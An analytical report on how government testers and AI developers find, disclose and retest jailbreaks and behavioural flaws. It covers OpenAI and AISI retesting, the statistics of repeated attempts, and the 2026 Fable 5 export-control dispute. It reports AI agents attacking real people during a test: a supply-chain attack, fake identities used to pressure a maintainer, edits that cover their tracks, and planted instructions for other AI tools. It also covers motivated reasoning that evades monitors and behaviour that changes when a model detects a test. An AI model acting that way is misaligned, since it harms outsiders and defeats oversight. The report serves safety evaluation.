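In 2025, AISI and OpenAI went through rounds of attack and repair on OpenAI's biological safeguards, with AISI reporting about once a week on average. OpenAI used the results to build special test configurations so that the next round could concentrate on a suspected weakness.

AISI found universal jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI made them into a test set, which it used both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. This is a good way to make sure an old flaw does not return. Passing the test is weaker evidence of protection against new attacks, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until it passes a test may fit it to that test. AISI's next round of attacks was a better check, since OpenAI had not seen them.

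AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, but neither side has published the hours or the number of flagged requests for each round. Those figures would show how much of the improvement came early and whether the safeguards were still improving when the intensive period ended.

The same figures would help distinguish narrow patches from broad fixes. The developer is probably removing whole groups of attacks if each new jailbreak takes testers longer to find than the last, and probably blocking attacks one by one if each still takes only an afternoon. Across several generations of models, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. But when AISI and OpenAI ran several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 in 2026, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long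 agentic tasks.

The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because the earlier work concerned biology and AISI had more information in 2026, including immediate feedback from the classifiers. Still, the later rounds give little sign that testers were about to run out of flaws to find. The two sides need to agree beforehand on a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of expert hours without a new universal jailbreak, because otherwise testing will end when the launch date arrives.

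### How many clean attempts are enough

Suppose engineers repeat an attack 20 times after a fix and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% standard makes this chance 5%, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 20 attempts that is about 14%, so the engineers can't tell from this test whether the fix worked perfectly or the attack still succeeds as often as one time in seven.

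Twenty attempts are enough to show that the Kestrel fix did something. If the attack still worked half the time, 20 failures in a row would happen about once in a million tests. But the company wants to know whether the attack is now rare enough to ignore, and that takes a much larger test:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
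| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim of "below 1%". If one attempt succeeds, she can't discard it and start again. She would need about 473 attempts in total, with no further successes, to support the same claim.

Even a 1% leak may be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the leak to about 0.05%, and a tester would need more than 5,800 clean attempts to confirm it. In general, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Nobody can do that by hand for every flaw, so serious retesting has to rely on automated attacks and graders. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra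 accounts for repeated attempts by passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated prompts often are not. A classifier that reads only the request will usually give identical text the same score, so sending it 300 times tests the classifier hardly more than sending it once. Spreading the attempts over variants helps, but leaves less evidence about each. With 10 variants and 30 failed attempts on each, the average success rate is probably below 1%, but any single variant could still succeed almost 10% of the time. A developer that reports a 0% success rate after a fix should also report the number of attempts and variants.

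### The cost in wrongly blocked requests

Most fixes that make a classifier stricter also block some people with legitimate questions. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

SecureBio, an outside tester, measured the trade-off in biology. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI roughly halved the share of harmful requests that got through, but the model became almost five times as likely to refuse harmless ones. That trade-off may be good for the public as a whole, though the extra refusals would affect a vaccine researcher more than most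 users.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a vulnerability is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security professionals. Separate access of this kind lets OpenAI keep a strict fix for everyone else, but the fix also blocks legitimate work by defenders who haven't applied or whom OpenAI has turned down.

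Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's attempt to reduce the trade-off. The exchange classifier was more robust than the older pair but needed about 50% more computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe therefore needs almost no extra computing power. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens (short pieces of text) so that one odd word would not get a harmless answer flagged.

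When the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The probe can flag too readily without causing many wrong refusals, because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, without blocking any of it. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in every 110 flagged.

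Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. They count a flaw as high-risk if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | High-risk flaws found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
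| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The headline drop in refusals is from 0.38% of requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, to 0.05%. But Anthropic's more recent version of the old design refused just 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for only a small part of that drop. The final version also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. The largest and clearest gain is that the new design needs less computing power, which matters because a developer is more likely to run a strong safeguard on every request if it takes little computing power.

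The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. At the old system's rate, testers would have found an average of between three and four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounty terms, the questions and the protected model also changed between some of the tests. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that got either of the last two versions to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

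### Whether testers saw the version that went on sale

Developers often keep adjusting safeguards until the day of release, so the last government test may apply to a system that no customer will use. The public record of retesting is patchy:

| Product | What government testers attacked | What happened before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | The released product | OpenAI fixed the flaws in one business day but reports no retest by CAISI |
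| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A representative version before launch | OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final ones |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The final launch safeguards | AISI was still extending its jailbreak at release |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Several successive versions | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks but reports no final check by AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI tested the model before release | OpenAI credits private testers for the safeguard tests and mentions no government retest |

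The clearest gap in testing fixes involves GPT-5.5. AISI could not check the final safeguards because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but it has published nothing that shows whether the final safeguards blocked AISI's jailbreak.

The other cases are less clear, because a developer may not mention a retest that took place. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it fixed everything its four private testing firms found before launch, but describes its response to AISI's jailbreaks more cautiously. Readers of the system card can't tell whether AISI retried its last jailbreaks on the released version.

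Testers may also use a different version on purpose. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network, it was running without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test therefore did not measure how well those protections work.

Even a verified fix may not last into the next model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. About two months earlier, OpenAI had replayed old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no significant decline in resistance. Developers therefore need to keep every reported attack and rerun it, with variants, on each new release.

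Developers could easily avoid much of the remaining confusion. A developer could give each combination of model, classifiers and settings an identifier, and list in the system card the identifiers of the combination it released and the last one government testers checked. Before a retest, it could also send the testers a few requests with known results. If their results did not match, the testers would discover the faulty configuration in minutes, while there was still time to replace it.

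## Reporting flaws in how the model itself behaves

A model can also break its rules when nobody is trying to make it do so. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine test of hacking ability when AI agents began targeting real people outside the test. AISI had to report a flaw in the models, warn the people affected and account for its own mistakes.

### A flaw without an attacker

A jailbreak exposes a flaw in the safeguards, which fail to stop a user from getting forbidden help. A model has a behavioural flaw if it does something forbidden to carry out a legitimate request. OpenAI planned for both with GPT-6 Astra, treating malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm.

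OpenAI found an example when it simulated its employees' coding work. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking for permission. There was no hostile prompt for a classifier to learn from. To report such a flaw, a tester has to describe the task, the tools, the instructions and every step the model took beforehand, of which there may be hundreds.

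The behaviour may also appear in only a few runs. In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one run out of 35. If that was the true rate, a developer who repeated the test 20 times would have a 56% chance of missing the behaviour. Long agentic tasks take far more time and money than single prompts, so the developer can't easily run hundreds more.

The severity scales for jailbreaks don't help much in rating behavioural flaws. Two of the four axes on the CJS scale measure how easily an attacker can find and use a technique, but a behavioural flaw can cause harm without an attacker. Classifiers can block some of that harm, but the model may show the same tendency in work that no classifier covers, so the developer may have to retrain the model or decide not to release it.

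### AISI's July 2026 incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to compare a new cyber range with one it already used. A cyber range is a simulated network that agents try to break into. The institute ran the challenge 122 times on seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

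In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is only a rough guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left there.

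The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target may install. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and hid instructions where their AI coding tools might read them, which is agent hijacking by another AI agent.

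A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that some of Mythos 5's own guardrails kept it from more extensive hacking.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. The model also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The code was meant for the test network, the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

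### Whom AISI told, and when

AISI's security team discovered the activity because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25 | The evaluation and the unsanctioned actions begin |
| July 28 | AISI detects the activity, ends all the runs and isolates the machines within about an hour |
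| Before August 4 | AISI notifies GitHub, and they work together to remove what the agents left and tell the affected users |
| August 3 | AISI tells OpenAI |
| August 4 | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |
| October 23 | AISI publishes its investigation of the causes |

OpenAI therefore heard about the incident six days after AISI discovered it and one day before the public heard. AISI's post does not give the date it told Anthropic.

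An embargo of several months would have made little sense, because the attackers were AISI's own agents and AISI had already stopped them. The people the agents had targeted needed a quick warning, because fake accounts and hidden instructions could still have misled them or their software. When testers find a jailbreak in private testing, there is usually nobody outside the two organisations to warn.

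Developers also need time to check whether their models have done the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes such a search, which followed four separate incidents in tests built by one of its partners. Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A developer that learns of an incident one day before publication can't finish such a search in time to tell the public what it found. AISI may have needed most of the six days to review its 122 runs, but it could have given OpenAI a preliminary warning once it knew that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

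### The tester's share of the blame

AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and it never specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope.

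The programmer Simon Willison found it surprising that AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. With the classifiers off as well, he thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". He is right that AISI could have prevented them, since blocking the agents' access to GitHub would have kept them from deceiving anyone there. But the behavior is still a flaw in the model, because in some runs Mythos 5 acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, and nobody had told it to deceive people.

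Private testers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's account also covers Irregular, a security firm that told the models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident notification.

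AISI has since tightened its controls, and it ran its hardest cyber range without internet access. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another setup error gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended. Testers will probably keep making such errors, so an access agreement should require them to report their own incidents as well as flaws in the developer's models.

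After an incident like this, the tester has an interest in blaming the model and the developer in blaming the test. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings and each published an analysis. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

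### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary the model used to keep track of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with another AI system simulating the internet.

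After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A tester who had only asked the model what it would do could have missed the flaw.

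The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which human programmers also use. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they could not confirm this without training details that only Anthropic has. The tester and the developer therefore need to work out the cause of such a flaw together, whereas a tester who finds a jailbreak can hand over a working attack and let the developer block it.

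Motivated reasoning also makes the behaviour harder to catch. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

AISI used what it learned from the incident to build a test for other models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) created 100 scenarios in which a model has to solve a difficult hacking challenge against a specified target. The model starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts and seems to have internet access, but another AI model generates every response that appears to come from the outside world. They ran each scenario five times with the cyber classifiers off.

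GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as complete if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its result is less certain.

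The testers took a closer look at the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often. The model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so part of the remedy may be to have a person answer these requests.

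Clearer instructions also helped. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Developers could recommend this addition to customers immediately, much as software companies recommend a safer setting until a patch is ready. It would reduce the risk but not fix the underlying flaw.

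### What OpenAI did with the result

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The system card included results from an earlier version of AISI's test, in which the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published the 29.2% figure on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

At launch, OpenAI added monitoring for unauthorised behaviour whenever customers' versions of the model use tools. It attributes this to its experience using the model internally, so AISI's findings may not have changed anything. When OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor that saw all the model's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes rated the sabotage as too minor to alert the security team.

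OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's simulations ranked the two models the other way round. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on forbidden parts of the test infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can learn to leave the test infrastructure alone and still attack strangers on the internet. Neither test alone shows that a model stays within limits in general.

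### When the model notices the test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. If a model detects that the people it is attacking are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test results will overstate the danger. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the simulations for their October investigation, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated.

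Souly and colleagues still found GPT-6 Astra's behaviour concerning. It sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the simulation errors it claimed to have found did not exist. In one case it decided that a 64-character code was fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The best reason to take the results seriously is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

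A model may instead realise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The October investigation covered eight models. Mythos 5 attempted a complete attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the apparent improvement was real. Running the test more times would not resolve this if the models recognised it every time.

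If a developer can't show that retraining has worked, it may have to keep the model from users. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes how the company deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the breach and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never intended to release that prototype, so this was a fairly small sacrifice. It made a much bigger one when it later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links to concern about this kind of behaviour. A government tester who reports a behavioural flaw shortly before a launch may be asking the developer to suspend it too.

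## When government and developer disagree: the Fable 5 case of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model it had released three days earlier. Anthropic did not agree, and that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. The dispute was over a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials believed the jailbreak gave users access to a dangerous hacking tool, while Anthropic believed it showed the model doing routine repair work that weaker models could also do.

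### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing vulnerabilities in important software.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
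| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, morning | Senior White House officials meet to discuss it |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
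| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The order did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for all of them. An export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

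The partial restoration on June 26 applied only to Mythos 5. Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). He wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 that week, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

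### Who told whom, and when

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the report reached the government. On June 11, Jassy mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

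Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) makes the contact sound less accidental. It cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, and Amazon refuses to discuss the matter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but nobody has published their findings.

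It matters whether Anthropic had Amazon's report before the government acted, because a developer can't fix a flaw that nobody has described to it. On June 15, Kahn wrote in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon had "promptly notified" Anthropic before Jassy's conversations with officials, but they gave no date.

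Anthropic's account suggests that the company learned of Amazon's findings early, but doesn't establish exactly when. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and had checked that other models could do what the report described. Axios reported that Anthropic's executives had made the same argument to officials in calls that day. They could hardly have done so without knowing what Amazon had found.

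Anthropic therefore very probably had Amazon's findings before the order arrived, and may have had them for a day or more. It apparently did not have the government's evidence. The company said that officials had described the jailbreak only orally and that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, so it had to infer which report they meant. The officials' claim that Anthropic knew about the problem is compatible with Anthropic's claim that the government had told it very little.

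### What the researchers got Fable 5 to do

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to inspect the code for security problems, but went ahead when the researchers presented the work as repair. They then used a manual process with several steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

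Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass. People who defend software spend their days finding bugs, fixing them and checking that the fixes work, and a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. She concludes that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model worse at this work.

She is right that the task was defensive, but an attacker could ask for the same thing. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, so the technique could also lead someone to bugs the software's owner hadn't fixed. The important question is how much the technique would add to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

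Anthropic answered that he would gain nothing. It reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is the strongest published evidence on either side, because anyone with Amazon's report could check it. But outsiders don't have the report, and Anthropic did not publish its prompts or say how many attempts each model needed. Anthropic's first description, on June 12, was also incomplete. It mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and left out the exploit code and the planted vulnerabilities, which are a harder test because a model can't have read about them in its training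 data. Neither omission makes the finding dangerous if weaker models can match it, but officials who had seen the full report may have thought Anthropic was playing it down.

Other experts' support was broad but mostly indirect. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting bugs. Their judgment is useful evidence about the tools already available, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, did comment on the report's contents. He said Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity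 information", GeekWire reported.

### The administration's evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He argued that a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic itself had promoted the view that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials were partly relying on the company's own assessment.

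A credible source is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is. The White House did have the findings checked. An official told Politico that the NSA had looked at them and that the administration felt it had "proof". It is unclear what the NSA proved. It may have confirmed only that the prompts worked, which Anthropic did not deny, without comparing Fable 5 with other models.

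Administration officials made a much stronger claim, telling FOX Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that were true, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would be badly wrong. No public evidence supports the claim, and it contradicts Moussouris's and Morris's descriptions. The NSA's analysis might support it, but the government has not released that analysis.

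On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before June 12, or whether it had examined Amazon's findings by then.

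AISI's work makes it harder to explain the government's reaction by the severity of the flaw alone. On the published evidence, the jailbreak AISI found before the release was more serious than Amazon's, yet it did not stop the launch. Amazon's report had the advantage of coming from a chief executive who could speak to the treasury secretary the same day.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. According to Politico, Amodei took part in three calls on June 12. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to taking the model down. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

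The two sides also disagree about how long he had. A senior White House official said the administration had begged the company for hours. A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, just a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. The timing is consistent with both accounts. A deadline given at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, but Lutnick's order did not arrive until nearly three hours later, so officials evidently kept talking after the deadline.

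Amodei clearly did not agree to withdraw the model. That is different from refusing to repair it, though an official who believed there was an emergency might not have seen much difference. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially held that the jailbreak was "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic probably did think so. It had tested the safeguards with the government before release and says it had explicit approval to launch. It had also said publicly that some narrow jailbreaks were inevitable. An administration official quoted in the same article saw this as evidence against the company, because it had known that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

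### Other reasons for distrust

Officials already had little trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

A disagreement over Mythos is more clearly relevant. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive the model and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access at the government's request, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

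Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. He could not find out which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said that the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

These suspicions may explain the odd scope of the order. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although a jailbreak of Fable 5 should make no difference to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners. He also restricted only foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. The order makes more sense as a way to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, the danger Lutnick named in his letter. But if that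 was the main concern, officials were asking Anthropic to fix one problem while they worried about another, and no change to Fable 5's safeguards could have fully satisfied them.

### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The main technical result was a new classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker.

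That figure is hard to assess without the number of attempts and variants tested, and even a failure rate below 1% may let a persistent attacker through. Anthropic also makes the claim only for the "specific technique", so it may have blocked one way of producing the behaviour and left similar ones open. If weaker models do the same work without any bypass, these gaps matter little for security.

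The new classifier hinders ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8, but has not said how many more. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any fix would hurt defenders. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its results, and Anthropic does not give the dates or methods of the tests. If the old safeguards deserved that description, the case for an emergency order looks weaker. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and CAISI's general verdict does not show how serious this one was.

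In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter of June 30. They are to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

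- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will assign technical staff to work alongside those testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards built in response.
- It will share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research.

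Anthropic also promised to start countering the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and to have staff monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The government has made no comparable public promise to show Anthropic its evidence next time. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the precise terms of the commitments remain secret. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order.

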